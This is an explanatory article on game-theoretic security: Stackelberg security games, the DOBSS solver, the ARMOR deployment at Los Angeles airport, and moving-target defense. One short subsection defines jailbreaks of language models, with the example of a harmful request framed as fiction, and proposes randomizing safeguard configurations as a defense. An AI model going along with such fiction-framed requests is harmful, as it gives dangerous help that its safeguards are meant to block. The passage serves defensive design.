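# Game-theoretic models of moving-target defense and optimal randomization

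## The basic ideas of security games and moving-target defense

A security game is a mathematical model of a contest between a defender, who has too few guards or tools to protect everything at once, and an attacker, who chooses where to strike. Moving-target defense is a practice in computer security in which the defender keeps changing a system's configuration so that what an attacker has learned about it becomes outdated. Both depend on randomness, and game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide, can show how the defender should randomize. Game theory is used in security for police checkpoints, air marshals and wildlife patrols, and the same reasoning applies to web servers and to language models that some users try to trick.

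### A guard with two doors

Suppose a warehouse has an east door and a west door, and one night guard who can stand at only one of them. If the guard stands at the east door every night, a burglar who watches for a week will come in by the west door. Alternating between the doors or following a more elaborate rota does not help for long, because a burglar who has worked out the pattern knows where the guard will be tonight. But if the guard chooses a door each night by tossing a coin, the burglar cannot learn the result in advance, however long he watches. Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues (2009), in *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games*, start from the same observation that attackers can exploit any predictable placing of police officers, dog teams or checkpoints.

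An *action*, also called a "pure strategy", is one thing a player can do. The guard can stand east or west, and the burglar can try east or west. A *payoff* is a number for how good an outcome is for a player. Suppose a successful break-in is worth 1 to the burglar and −1 to the guard, and a night when the burglar runs into the guard is worth 0 to both. The contest is then a *zero-sum game*, meaning that one player's gain always equals the other's loss.

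A *mixed strategy*, or *mixture*, is a probability distribution over a player's possible actions, such as "east with probability 0.8, west with probability 0.2". The *draw* is the single action chosen at random from the mixture on a particular night. Even a burglar who knows the mixture exactly does not know tonight's draw, which is why randomizing is useful. Since outcomes depend on chance, players compare average payoffs.

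A *best response* is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If a guard stands at the east door with probability 0.8, the burglar's best response is to try the west door, which is unguarded on 80% of nights. The guard's *minimax strategy* is the mixture that minimizes the burglar's best achievable payoff. When the two doors matter equally, the guard chooses each with probability 0.5, and the burglar gets in half the time at either door. If the guard favors one door, the burglar does better at the other. Randomizing can't guarantee a success rate below one half, because a single guard can cover only one door at a time.

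A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other. If the guard and the burglar each choose a door by tossing a fair coin, neither can do better by changing strategy alone. If the guard favors the east door, the burglar will go west every night. The guard would then rather stand west every night, the burglar would switch to the east door, and their strategies would keep changing. The concept suits games in which players choose at the same time, without seeing each other's choice.

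Burglars often watch the guard before they act, and a *Stackelberg game* models this case better. Economists first used it to study markets with two competing firms. One player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other, the follower, sees it and then responds. Here the guard leads by committing to how often to stand at each door. The burglar watches long enough to learn those frequencies, then picks a door without knowing which one the guard will be at.

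Stackelberg games need a rule for ties, since a guard who chooses a door by a fair coin flip can leave the burglar indifferent between the two. The usual solution is the *strong Stackelberg equilibrium*, which is the leader's best commitment when the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor. This assumption seems to favor the defender, but Kiekintveld and colleagues point out that the leader can often bring about the favorable choice by changing the mixture very slightly. Suppose the owner would much rather lose what is behind the west door, while the burglar values both equally. If the guard stands at the east door slightly more than half the time, the burglar will strictly prefer the west. Minimax, Nash and strong Stackelberg strategies are the same in two-player zero-sum games with finitely many actions, but they can differ in other games.

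### The formal model

A security game extends the warehouse example to more doors, more guards and more varied payoffs. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) describes a version in which the attacker may attack any one of several *targets*, and the defender assigns *resources*, such as guards or dog teams, to those targets. Each defender action is one complete assignment. In this model, two guards at a target protect it no better than one, so only which targets are covered matters, and a row of ones and zeros can record that. With three targets, the row (1, 1, 0) means that the first two are covered and the third is not.

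The *coverage probability* of a target is the chance that the target is guarded under the defender's mixture. If the defender uses (1, 1, 0) on half of all days and (0, 1, 1) on the other half, the first and third targets have a coverage probability of 0.5 and the second has 1. Some assignments may be impossible, so the defender cannot always achieve every set of coverage probabilities. For example, US air marshals who fly out have to fly back, so the service can cover flights only in round tours.

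Each target carries four payoffs: one for the defender and one for the attacker if the attack meets a guard, and one for each of them if it does not. Kiekintveld and colleagues give this example for a single target:

| | Covered | Uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Defender | 5 | −20 |
| Attacker | −10 | 30 |

If the coverage probability is *c*, the defender's average payoff from an attack on this target is *c* × 5 + (1 − *c*) × (−20), and the attacker's is *c* × (−10) + (1 − *c*) × 30. At *c* = 0.5, the defender expects −7.5 and the attacker expects 10. At *c* = 0.8, the defender expects 0 and the attacker −2, and an attacker who knows this will look for a target with a higher expected payoff. Because the attacker's choice depends on the coverage of every target, the defender cannot set each target's coverage separately.

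The payoffs in the table do not cancel out, so this game is not zero-sum. Real conflicts rarely are, because the two sides care about different things. Korzhyk and colleagues mention the cost of mounting an attack and a target's propaganda value, which can matter a lot to an attacker and hardly at all to a defender.

The model's key assumption is that covering a target helps the defender and hurts the attacker. In the table, coverage raises the defender's payoff from −20 to 5 and lowers the attacker's from 30 to −10. Coverage must shift the payoffs in the same directions at every target, so more coverage always makes a target less attractive to the attacker. The assumption would fail for an attacker who wanted a shoot-out with the guards, but it is hard to dispute for thieves, smugglers and most saboteurs. The model also simplifies by making the payoffs depend only on which target the attacker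 picks and whether a guard is there, so guards at other targets don't affect the outcome.

Police and security agencies have used this model despite its simplicity. According to *Stackelberg Security Games* (2018), a survey of the field, the first deployment, in 2007, randomized checkpoints on the roads into Los Angeles International Airport.

### Moving-target defense

Computer security came to randomization by a different route. In October 2008 the US government launched a National Cyber Leap Year to find ways around security problems that seemed too hard to solve directly. The federal Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Program (NITRD) gathered 238 submissions from the technical community, and its steering group for cybersecurity distilled them into five "new games". One was moving-target defense, which NITRD's *National Cyber Leap Year Program Development Framework*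 described with the slogan "Attacks only work once if at all". Participants at a summit in Arlington, Virginia, worked on the idea in August 2009, and NITRD's *National Cyber Leap Year Summit 2009 Co-Chairs’ Report* came out the next month. "Moving Target" was still among the research themes of the federal cybersecurity plan of December 2011, according to a presentation from NIST, the US standards agency.

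Moving-target defense was a response to computer systems whose addresses, software and settings stay the same for long periods, a practice that dates from when designers did not have to worry about malicious users. An attacker can map such a system, prepare an attack and reuse it on that system and similar ones. The co-chairs did not expect programmers to remove every flaw, and they thought that patching flaws one by one was no longer making much progress. If the system changes often enough, though, an attacker must repeat the reconnaissance for each break-in and cannot spread the work of one attack over many victims.

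The ideas behind moving-target defense are older than the term. Cho, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Proactive, Adaptive Defense*, trace them to 1970s work on fault tolerance, including n-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program independently so that a mistake in one version is unlikely to appear in the others. They compare moving-target defense to the shell game, in which a swindler shuffles three cups until the player loses track of the pea. They also distinguish it from deception, because a defender can move things around without deliberately giving the attacker false information, as a deceiver does.

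The most familiar moving-target defense is address space layout randomization. Many attacks direct a running program to a memory location where the attacker knows there is useful code. With this defense, the operating system loads the parts of a program at different, randomly chosen locations, so an attack that relies on an old address will usually miss. Cho and colleagues cite a study in which Farris and Cybenko used the opinions of cyber-defense experts to rate 39 moving-target techniques. The study rated randomizing memory layouts or instruction sets (the codes in which a processor receives its commands) best on cost and effectiveness, and randomizing networks worst. It measured effectiveness only by the extra work for the attacker, so the ranking does not show how many break-ins each technique prevents.

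Rotating a web server's stack, the set of programs that together run a website, is a larger-scale example. *Moving Target Defense for Web Applications using Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (Sengupta, Vadlamudi and colleagues, 2016) describes a site whose owner has written one version in the programming language Python and another in PHP. Each version can store its data in either a MySQL or a PostgreSQL database. That gives four *configurations*, or complete versions of the defended system. The owner runs one configuration for a while and then switches to another.

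This can be modeled as the guard's problem with few changes. The owner is the leader, because the site is running before anyone attacks it, and the attacker is the follower, who acts after studying the site for as long as necessary. Configurations replace patrols, and exploits, which are ready-made attacks on particular flaws, replace targets.

| | Patrol game | Moving-target defense |
|---|---|---|
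| Defender's action | an assignment of guards | a configuration |
| Attacker's action | a target | an exploit |
| The attack fails when | a guard is at the target | the running configuration lacks the flaw |
| The draw | today's assignment | the configuration now running |

Coverage probabilities also apply to moving-target defense. Suppose the owner runs each of the four stacks a quarter of the time. An exploit against MySQL works on two of them, so it fails half the time and its coverage probability is 0.5. An exploit that needs both PHP and MySQL works on only one, so its coverage probability is 0.75. A flaw in an operating system shared by all four stacks has a coverage probability of 0, however the owner rotates them. *Overlap* is the extent to which the same attack works on several configurations. The co-chairs of the 2009 summit had already warned that moving between identical copies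 of a system is no use, since they all share the same flaws.

Sengupta and colleagues based the payoffs on the National Vulnerability Database, a public US directory of known software flaws. Experts score each flaw for the damage it can do and for how easy it is to exploit. When an exploit succeeds, the defender loses the damage score and the attacker gains a score that reflects both damage and ease. When it fails, both sides get zero. The key assumption of security games, that the defender is better off and the attacker worse off when an attack fails, therefore still holds.

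Moving-target defense does not fit the basic patrol model exactly. A commander can send a guard to any door, but the owner of a website can cover an exploit only if one of the available configurations is immune to it. The basic patrol model also leaves out the *switching cost*, which is the money, downtime or quality the defender loses by changing configuration.

Sengupta, Chowdhary and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey of Moving Target Defenses for Network Security*, divide a moving-target defense into a set of configurations, a rule for when to switch and a rule for which configuration comes next. The defender can switch at fixed intervals or in response to an event, such as a suspected attack. The rule for choosing the next configuration has to be random because, given time, an attacker can learn any rule that isn't random. In the simplest models, this rule doesn't depend on earlier configurations,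 so it is a mixed strategy over configurations.

### Safeguards and jailbreaks

A *safeguard* is a measure that stops a language model, the kind of program behind AI chatbots, from giving harmful help. It may be refusal training, which teaches the model to turn down certain requests, or a separate filter that checks what users type and what the model writes. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets the model to give help that its safeguards should block, such as a dangerous request presented as a scene in a novel. A company that gives every user the same safeguards every day is much like the guard who always stands at the east door. Someone can try different wordings until one works, then reuse it and share it. The company could instead keep several configurations of safeguards and choose one at random for each user, conversation or day, so that a jailbreak developed against one configuration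 might fail against the next. Similarly, the 2019 survey by Sengupta and colleagues includes a system that switches among several spam filters to make it harder for a spammer to fool. The benefit of switching safeguards depends on how many jailbreaks work on all the configurations and how many tries a determined user gets.

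## How the best randomized patrol schedule is computed, and its use at Los Angeles airport

A guard who can watch only one of two equally valuable doors at a time does best by choosing between them with a fair coin toss. If one door leads to something more valuable, the guard should watch it more often, and a short calculation shows how much more. Patrol software does the same kind of calculation for games with hundreds of possible schedules and several kinds of attacker.

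### Two targets of unequal value

Suppose one guard protects two targets. An attacker gains 3 from the rich target or 1 from the poor target if it is unguarded, and nothing if the guard is there. The game is zero-sum, so the defender's best commitment is the minimax strategy.

Let *c* be the coverage probability of the rich target. The guard spends the rest of the time at the poor target, whose coverage probability is therefore 1 − *c*. An attack on the rich target succeeds with probability 1 − *c*, so it brings the attacker 3(1 − *c*) on average. An attack on the poor target succeeds whenever the guard is at the rich one, so it brings *c*. Raising *c* makes the rich target less attractive and the poor target more attractive. The attacker takes the better of the two, and the better one is worth least when they are equal:

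3(1 − *c*) = *c*, which gives *c* = 0.75.

| Guard's strategy | Attacker's payoff at the rich target | Attacker's payoff at the poor target | Attacker's best payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the time at each | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Always at the rich target | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 75% rich, 25% poor | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Randomizing with the wrong weights can be worse than not randomizing. The fair coin is the least predictable of the three, but it does worst because it leaves the rich target open half the time, and the attacker prefers that to a poor target that is always open.

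Weights in proportion to value are not always right either. If a third target worth 0.5 is added, proportional weights would put the guard at the rich target only two thirds of the time, and the attacker could expect 1 there. The best mixture is still 75% and 25%, with no coverage of the third target. The attacker can expect 0.75 at either of the other two targets, so he has no reason to attack the third for 0.5, and any time the guard spends there is wasted.

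### One linear program for each target

When the payoffs do not cancel out, the defender also cares which target the attacker picks. The survey *Stackelberg Security Games* gives an example with four targets and two guards, each of whom can protect any one target:

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Target 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender, if covered | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| Defender, if uncovered | −1 | −2 | −3 | −10 |
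| Attacker, if covered | −1 | −4 | −4 | −5 |
| Attacker, if uncovered | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 |

In 2006, Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published a general method for such games in *Computing the Optimal Strategy to Commit to*. For each target, the method considers only the mixtures that make attacking that target a best response for the attacker, and finds the one that is best for the defender. It then selects the best of these mixtures.

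Each of these searches is a linear program, a problem in which both the quantity to maximize and the limits on it are weighted sums of the unknowns. Computers solve linear programs quickly. In symbols, let *x*ᵢ be the probability that the defender uses action *i*, and let *R*ᵢⱼ and *C*ᵢⱼ be the defender's and the attacker's payoffs when the defender uses *i* and the attacker uses *j*. The program for attacker action *j* is:

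maximize Σᵢ *x*ᵢ*R*ᵢⱼ, subject to Σᵢ *x*ᵢ*C*ᵢⱼ ≥ Σᵢ *x*ᵢ*C*ᵢₖ for every other attacker action *k*,

where the *x*ᵢ are probabilities that add up to 1.

The four-target example is easier to work with in terms of the coverage probabilities *c*₁ to *c*₄, which add up to 2 because there are two guards. The attacker's expected payoff is 1 − 2*c*₁ from target 1, 2 − 6*c*₂ from target 2, 4 − 8*c*₃ from target 3 and 10 − 15*c*₄ from target 4. The program for target 1 maximizes *c*₁ while keeping target 1 at least as attractive to the attacker as the others. The resulting coverage probabilities are 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3, which give the attacker an expected payoff of 0 at every target.

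The programs for the other three targets give the same coverage, but the defender's payoff depends on which target the attacker picks. It is −0.5 for target 1, −1.67 for target 2, −1.5 for target 3 and −4.67 for target 4. The defender keeps the solution for target 1, and can break the attacker's tie by moving a little coverage from target 1 to the other three.

A later paper, *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, showed how to merge the separate programs into one. The calculation is therefore easy when there is only one kind of attacker and the list of defender actions is not too long.

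### Several types of attacker

Airport police do not know whether the next attacker will be a terrorist, a smuggler or an amateur, and these attackers have different goals. A Bayesian Stackelberg game assigns each attacker type its own payoffs and a probability of appearing. *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a 20% chance of a well-financed attacker and an 80% chance of an amateur. The defender must choose one randomized schedule to use against all types.

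Conitzer and Sandholm proved that finding the best mixture is NP-hard when the attacker may be one of several types. No known algorithm solves every large case of such a problem in reasonable time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Their method first requires the Harsanyi transformation, which merges the types into one attacker whose every action specifies what each type would do. Four types with eight actions each make 8⁴ = 4,096 combined actions, and each needs its own linear program.

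Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues (2008), in *Playing Games for Security*, avoided the conversion with an algorithm named DOBSS (Decomposed Optimal Bayesian Stackelberg Solver). It keeps the types apart, which loses nothing, because each type responds to the defender's mixture and not to what other types do. For type *l*, let *p*ˡ be its probability and let *R*ᵢⱼˡ and *C*ᵢⱼˡ be the payoffs as before. The unknown *q*ⱼˡ is 1 if type *l* chooses action *j* and 0 if it does not, *a*ˡ is the most that type *l* can get, and *M* is a very large constant. The problem is to

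maximize Σₗ Σᵢ Σⱼ *p*ˡ *R*ᵢⱼˡ *x*ᵢ *q*ⱼˡ,

which is the defender's average payoff over all types, subject to these constraints:

| Constraint | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Σᵢ *x*ᵢ = 1, with each *x*ᵢ between 0 and 1 | The defender's strategy is a probability distribution |
| Σⱼ *q*ⱼˡ = 1, with each *q*ⱼˡ either 0 or 1 | Each type chooses exactly one action |
| 0 ≤ *a*ˡ − Σᵢ *C*ᵢⱼˡ*x*ᵢ ≤ (1 − *q*ⱼˡ)*M*, for every *j* | The chosen action is a best response |

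The last constraint ensures that each type chooses an action with the highest payoff for that type. Its left half makes *a*ˡ at least as large as the payoff from every action. For an action that the type does not choose, *q*ⱼˡ is 0, and the right half only requires the difference between *a*ˡ and the payoff to be smaller than the huge number *M*, which is always true. For the chosen action, the right half limits this difference to 0, so that action's payoff must equal *a*ˡ and no other action can have a higher one.

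In the example of the guard with two unequal targets, the fair coin gives the attacker an expected gain of 1.5 at the rich target and 0.5 at the poor one, so *a* must be at least 1.5. If a solution had the attacker choose the poor target, *a* would also have to equal 0.5, which is impossible. This contradiction rules out solutions in which the attacker goes where the defender would like instead of where he expects to gain the most.

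One difficulty remains, which is that the objective multiplies two unknowns, *x*ᵢ and *q*ⱼˡ. Paruchuri and colleagues replace each product with a single unknown, *z*ᵢⱼˡ. For each attacker type, these form a table with a row for each defender action and a column for each attacker action. The column for the type's chosen action holds the defender's mixture, and every other column holds zeros. Five rules force the tables into that shape and carry over the old constraints:

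- Σᵢ Σⱼ *z*ᵢⱼˡ = 1. The entries in each table add up to 1.
- Σⱼ *z*ᵢⱼˡ ≤ 1. No row total exceeds 1, because the total of row *i* is the probability *x*ᵢ.
- *q*ⱼˡ ≤ Σᵢ *z*ᵢⱼˡ ≤ 1. The chosen column adds up to 1, which leaves nothing for the other columns.
- Σⱼ *z*ᵢⱼˡ = Σⱼ *z*ᵢⱼ¹. Each row total is the same for every type as it is for type 1. Without this rule the defender could use a different mixture against each type, which would require knowing who was coming.
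- The one-choice and best-response constraints stay as they were, with the row total in place of *x*ᵢ.

The result is a mixed-integer linear program, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Standard software solves such programs by branch and bound, fixing the yes-or-no choices one at a time and abandoning any partial set of choices that cannot beat the best solution found so far. The problem DOBSS solves is still NP-hard, and in the worst case the search goes through all 4,096 combinations. It can usually discard many of them, whereas the older method has to solve a linear program for every one.

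Paruchuri and colleagues compared the methods on simulated games in which a robot patrols a few houses against robbers of different types. With three houses and a 30-minute limit, the 2006 method could handle at most seven types, while DOBSS handled 14 in under ten seconds. With seven houses and more than eight types, DOBSS also exceeded the limit in almost every game.

### Coverage probabilities instead of schedules

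DOBSS handles many attacker types, but it requires a list of every defender action, and there are about 17 trillion ways to place 10 guards at 100 targets. In 2009, Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues avoided this list by solving directly for the probability that each target is guarded. Guards at other targets do not affect the payoffs of an attack, so these 100 probabilities are enough to calculate the expected payoffs.

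*Deployed Security Games for Patrol Planning*, by Ordóñez, Tambe and colleagues, gives one version of the program. It closely resembles DOBSS but uses the coverage *c*ₜ of each target instead of the probability of each schedule. Each attacker type again chooses one target, and the same kind of constraint with a large *M* ensures that this target is a best response. Other constraints keep each coverage probability between 0 and 1 and limit the total to what the available guards can provide.

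For a single attacker type and interchangeable guards, the defender does not need a linear program. The survey describes a bucket-filling method instead. In the example with targets worth 3, 1 and 0.5, the first two thirds of the guard's time go to the most valuable target, which lowers the attacker's payoff there to 1. The remaining third is divided between the two most valuable targets so that the attacker's payoffs at both stay equal. The guard's time runs out when both payoffs have fallen to 0.75, before the third target becomes worth attacking.

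When each guard protects one target, police can use a simple method to draw a schedule from the coverage probabilities. In the four-target solution, the probabilities laid end to end fill a line of length 2. Target 1's stretch runs from 0 to 0.5, and the stretches for targets 2, 3 and 4 end at 0.83, 1.33 and 2. Police pick a random point between 0 and 1, then send one guard to the target at that point and the other to the target exactly 1 further along. A draw of 0.2 sends guards to targets 1 and 3. No stretch is longer than 1, so the two guards never go to the same target, and each target is guarded with exactly its coverage probability.

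This shortcut fails when guards have to cover fixed groups of targets. Ordóñez and colleagues give the example of one air marshal who can fly either of two tours, flights 1 and 2 or flights 2 and 3. A schedule that covers flights 1 and 3 half the time each, and leaves flight 2 uncovered, would add up to one marshal, but no mixture of tours can produce it because both tours include flight 2.

Coverage probabilities also can't simply be added when patrols overlap. In another example from the survey, one team can protect targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4, and a second team can protect 1 and 4 or 2 and 3. If each team tosses a coin, each gives every target 50% coverage, but together they give every target 75% rather than 100%, because they always overlap at one target and leave another open. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr (2010), in *Complexity of Computing Optimal Stackelberg Strategies in Security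 Resource Allocation Games*, found that some problems with many guards are easy to solve and others are NP-hard even against one type of attacker. The hard cases involve patrols that each cover several targets. Some solvers for very large games start from a few schedules and add others only as needed, a method called column generation. Double-oracle solvers build up the attacker's list of actions in the same way.

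### ARMOR at Los Angeles International Airport

Soon after DOBSS was developed, researchers at the University of Southern California built it into ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring over Routes), a scheduling program for the police at Los Angeles International Airport. In August 2007, the police began using ARMOR to schedule checkpoints on the roads into the airport, and that November they began using it for dog patrols in the terminals. They kept using it after a six-month trial ended in February 2008.

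ARMOR builds a new game for each time slot. Security experts supplied formulas that turn conditions such as passenger numbers into payoffs, and officers enter how many checkpoints or dog teams they have. Each attacker type can attack one road or terminal or, in the checkpoint game, stay away. DOBSS computes the mixture, and ARMOR draws a schedule from it. Pita and colleagues describe a case with two checkpoints for three roads, where roads A and B matter a lot and road C matters little. The mixture might place the checkpoints on A and B with probability 0.7 and on each of the other two pairs with probability 0.15.

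Officers can override the draw, for example after a tip about a particular road, but this can make the schedule easier to predict. If an officer forbids a checkpoint on road C, the only pair left is A and B, and the schedule becomes fully predictable. ARMOR therefore warns officers who force an unlikely combination or forbid a likely one, but the decision remains theirs. *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) reports that officers did not change the schedules in practice.

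The largest games were for the dog patrols, with 784 possible police actions and 8 actions for each attacker type. Pita and colleagues timed the solvers on a week of these games. DOBSS took at most 80 seconds to solve them with all four attacker types the police wanted, whereas the 2006 method could not solve them with more than two types in 20 minutes.

They also compared ARMOR's randomized schedule with one that sends dogs to every terminal equally often. On a Friday, three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule gave the police a higher expected payoff (1.37) than six teams on the uniform schedule (−1.47). Six teams on ARMOR's schedule gave 4.50.

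These payoffs, however, come from the model itself. The researchers computed how an attacker with the assumed payoffs would respond to each schedule, then scored the result with those same payoffs, so an optimal mixture could not do worse than a uniform one. The comparison does show that the gain is large if the model is right. Pita, Jain and colleagues state the same condition in *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security*, where they call the schedules optimal assuming that the payoffs are accurate.

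Some tests examined how much the payoffs affect the schedule. When Pita and colleagues varied the share of two attacker types between 10% and 90%, the best mixture of checkpoints barely changed. Taylor and colleagues multiplied the police's losses from successful attacks by four. The schedules for one and three checkpoints stayed the same, and the schedule for two changed slightly. This was a mild test because it left the attacker's payoffs unchanged. In the four-target example above, the attacker's payoffs completely determine the coverage, so multiplying all the defender's losses by four would not change it. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that other changes to the payoffs can alter the schedule a great deal.

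ARMOR also assumes that attackers observe the defender's mixed strategy perfectly and respond to it optimally. In laboratory games where volunteers played the attacker, its schedules outperformed uniformly random ones in every condition tested, including some in which the volunteers could not see the defender's strategy. Terrorists may behave differently from volunteers, but these results do not depend on the model's assumptions about how people choose.

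### Evidence from the field

The best argument for ARMOR may be that the system it replaced was predictable. Before 2007, the airport police set up one checkpoint a day, left it in place all day and moved it through a fixed, repeating sequence. Anyone who worked out the sequence could predict the checkpoint's location on any date. In the two-target game, an attacker who knows such a schedule waits until the guard is at the poor target and gains 3, four times what the best mixture allows. Almost any sensible randomization would have been an improvement, so the case for randomizing at the airport is stronger than the case for ARMOR's exact weights.

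Police made several arrests at checkpoints that ARMOR had scheduled, mostly of people trying to bring weapons into the airport. In January 2009 alone, seven stops turned up firearms and led to five arrests. One stop uncovered 16 handguns, 4 rifles, a pistol and an assault rifle. Pita and colleagues caution that this was not a controlled experiment. A larger budget let the police run several checkpoints at once instead of one, and they also started moving them during the day. Either change could have produced more arrests without any game theory. The detection rate is also unknown, because nobody knows how many weapons got past the checkpoints.

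Senior officers thought the program worked. James Butts, who directed the airport police, told *Newsweek* that the random placement made travelers safer, and a team of Israeli transport-security experts judged ARMOR a key part of the airport's defenses. These reviewers would probably have noticed an obvious failure, but they could not measure how many attacks ARMOR had prevented. Taylor and colleagues, two of whom had helped build ARMOR, concluded that the evidence strongly favored it over uniform or hand-made schedules. They also listed gaps in the evidence, including the lack of an effective measure of deterrence and of any estimate of running costs. Comparing results with ARMOR switched on and off would be a cleaner test, but they considered it impractical at best and possibly unethical.

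### Later deployments

The US Federal Air Marshal Service has used a related system, IRIS, since 2009. Scheduling air marshals is a much larger problem than scheduling patrols at the airport, because there are tens of thousands of commercial flights a day. Marshals can take only tours that start from their own office and allow time to change planes. Ordóñez and colleagues report that both IRIS and ARMOR eventually used the compact program with coverage probabilities.

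The US Coast Guard adopted PROTECT to schedule its harbor patrols, first in Boston and later in New York, Los Angeles and other ports. The Transportation Security Administration tried GUARDS for scheduling security activities at an undisclosed airport. By 2018 the agency was also evaluating a game for screening air passengers in which the defender has more than 10³³ possible strategies, far too many for DOBSS to handle.

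Other programs deal with more common offenses. TRUSTS scheduled patrols against fare evasion on the Los Angeles Metro, and the Coast Guard tested MIDAS against overfishing. PAWS plans patrols against poachers. Rangers tried it in Malaysia and in Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda, and it had become part of regular operations by 2018. Most of these programs came from the University of Southern California and its spin-offs, but other groups had started testing security games for traffic monitoring in Israel and drug interdiction in Chile and Argentina.

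The 2018 survey lists these deployments among the most successful applications of game theory. It records that agencies adopted the programs, which shows they found them usable, but not how many crimes the programs prevented. Fare evasion and poaching should be easier to study than terrorism because they happen often enough to count. But the model may fit them less well than it fits airport security, because fare dodgers and poachers often act on impulse instead of working out the best response to a patrol schedule.

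## What a defender gains by committing to a strategy first

ARMOR assumes that attackers study the police's mixture before they strike. Some attackers won't bother, and others can't, for example because the officers are in plain clothes. The two sides then effectively choose at the same time, and the best mixture for that game can differ from the best one to commit to. But Korzhyk and colleagues showed that in many security games, a police commander can choose her mixture without knowing whether anyone is watching.

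### Why it helps to move first

A small game illustrates the value of commitment. The leader picks a row, the follower picks a column, and each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

| | *c* | *d* |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| *b* | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If they choose at the same time, the leader plays *a*, which gives her 1 more than *b* whichever column the follower picks. The follower can work this out, so he plays *c* and both get 1. This is the only Nash equilibrium.

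Now suppose the leader can commit to a row and the follower can see her commitment. If she commits to *b*, his best response is *d*, and she gets 2. She gains even though *a* is better for her against either column, because her commitment changes his choice. An even mixture of the two rows is better still. The follower then expects 0.5 from either column, and if he picks *d*, she averages 2.5. Hardly any of this gain depends on how he breaks the tie. Conitzer (2016) points out in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* that if the leader plays *a* with probability 0.49, *d* is strictly better for the follower and she still averages 2.49.

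Announcing a plan does not commit the leader to it. If she only says she will play *b*, she will prefer to play *a* when the time comes, and a follower who knows this will play *c*. Police come close to a real commitment when they let a program draw their schedules and then follow those schedules.

The leader can make her mixture public, but she also has to hide which row is drawn. If the follower sees the row, he answers *a* with *c* and *b* with *d*, so the even mixture gives her only 1.5, less than she would get by committing to *b* outright.

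In security, it also matters whether the attacker sees the defender's actual choice or knows only the probabilities behind it. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a defender has one perfect sensor for two routes, and an attacker can use either route or both. An undetected intrusion is worth 3 to the attacker and −1 to the defender, and a detected one is worth −1 to the attacker and 1 to the defender. If the attacker can see the sensor, he takes the other route and the defender gets −1. If he knows only that each route has the sensor half the time, he expects to gain 1 on each and uses both. The sensor then catches one of the two intrusions, and the defender gets 0.

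Committing to a single action can be a mistake. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who announces "rock" loses to paper, but committing to play each action a third of the time does no harm. More generally, von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved that a leader who can commit to any mixture does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium. This is because if the leader commits to her part of a Nash equilibrium, every action the follower was using is still a best response. If he picks the one she likes best, she gets at least as much as when he mixed among them, and some other commitment may give her more.

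This argument assumes that the follower breaks ties in the defender's favor. Without that assumption, the defender's payoff can fall anywhere in a range, but Conitzer notes that this range is still at least as favorable as the range of her Nash equilibrium payoffs. In zero-sum games, committing to the best mixed strategy neither helps nor hurts her.

### When the defender need not know whether she is watched

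Korzhyk and colleagues proved that the defender's Nash strategies in a security game are exactly her minimax strategies, even when the game is not zero-sum. Their proof constructs a zero-sum copy of the game, which keeps the attacker's payoffs and gives the defender their negatives. The attacker's best responses are the same in both games, and the defender's incentives differ only in scale. Extra coverage at a target is worth the probability of an attack there multiplied by the difference a guard makes to her payoff. If a guard makes twice as much difference in the original game as in the copy, doubling the probability of attack in the copy gives her the same incentive as in the original. After this rescaling at every target, each Nash equilibrium of the original matches one of the copy with the same mixed strategy for the defender. Nash and minimax strategies coincide in a zero-sum game,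 and the minimax strategy depends only on the attacker's payoffs, so the result also holds in the original game.

Suppose a defender has one guard for three targets. Each target is worth 1 to the attacker if unguarded and 0 if guarded. The defender gets 1, 2 or 3 for catching him at targets 1, 2 and 3 respectively, and nothing if she misses him. Her only Nash equilibrium strategy is to guard each target a third of the time, even though she values the catches differently. The attacker then chooses target 1 most often, and her expected payoff is 6/11, or about 0.55. If she instead commits first and he sees her probabilities before attacking, she can guard target 3 slightly less often than the others. He then attacks target 3, and her expected payoff nearly doubles to almost 1.

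The same zero-sum copy shows that the equilibria of a security game are interchangeable, which means that any Nash strategy for the defender forms an equilibrium with any Nash strategy for the attacker. The defender therefore need not guess which equilibrium the attacker has in mind. Many other games lack this property. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right, but they crash if one keeps left and the other keeps right.

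Korzhyk and colleagues connect these results to commitment by also assuming that every subset of a schedule is itself a schedule, which means a patrol may skip any of its stops. Under this assumption, every strong Stackelberg strategy for the defender is also a minimax strategy, and therefore a Nash strategy.

Suppose, for contradiction, that the defender's best commitment left the attacker with more than the minimax value. The minimax mixture must cover his preferred targets under that commitment more heavily, because it holds him to a lower payoff. The defender can start from the minimax mixture and have patrols occasionally skip these targets until each is worth slightly more than the minimax value to him. He still prefers these targets to all others, but they now have more coverage than under the supposed best commitment. The defender is therefore better off whichever one he attacks,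 so the original commitment was not the best.

Where the condition holds, the defender can use her Stackelberg mixture without knowing whether the attacker is watching. It is the best commitment against an attacker who is watching and a best response to any equilibrium strategy used by one who is not. An attacker who is not watching might not play an equilibrium strategy, since working one out requires knowing the defender's payoffs, but a minimax mixture still limits what he can gain.

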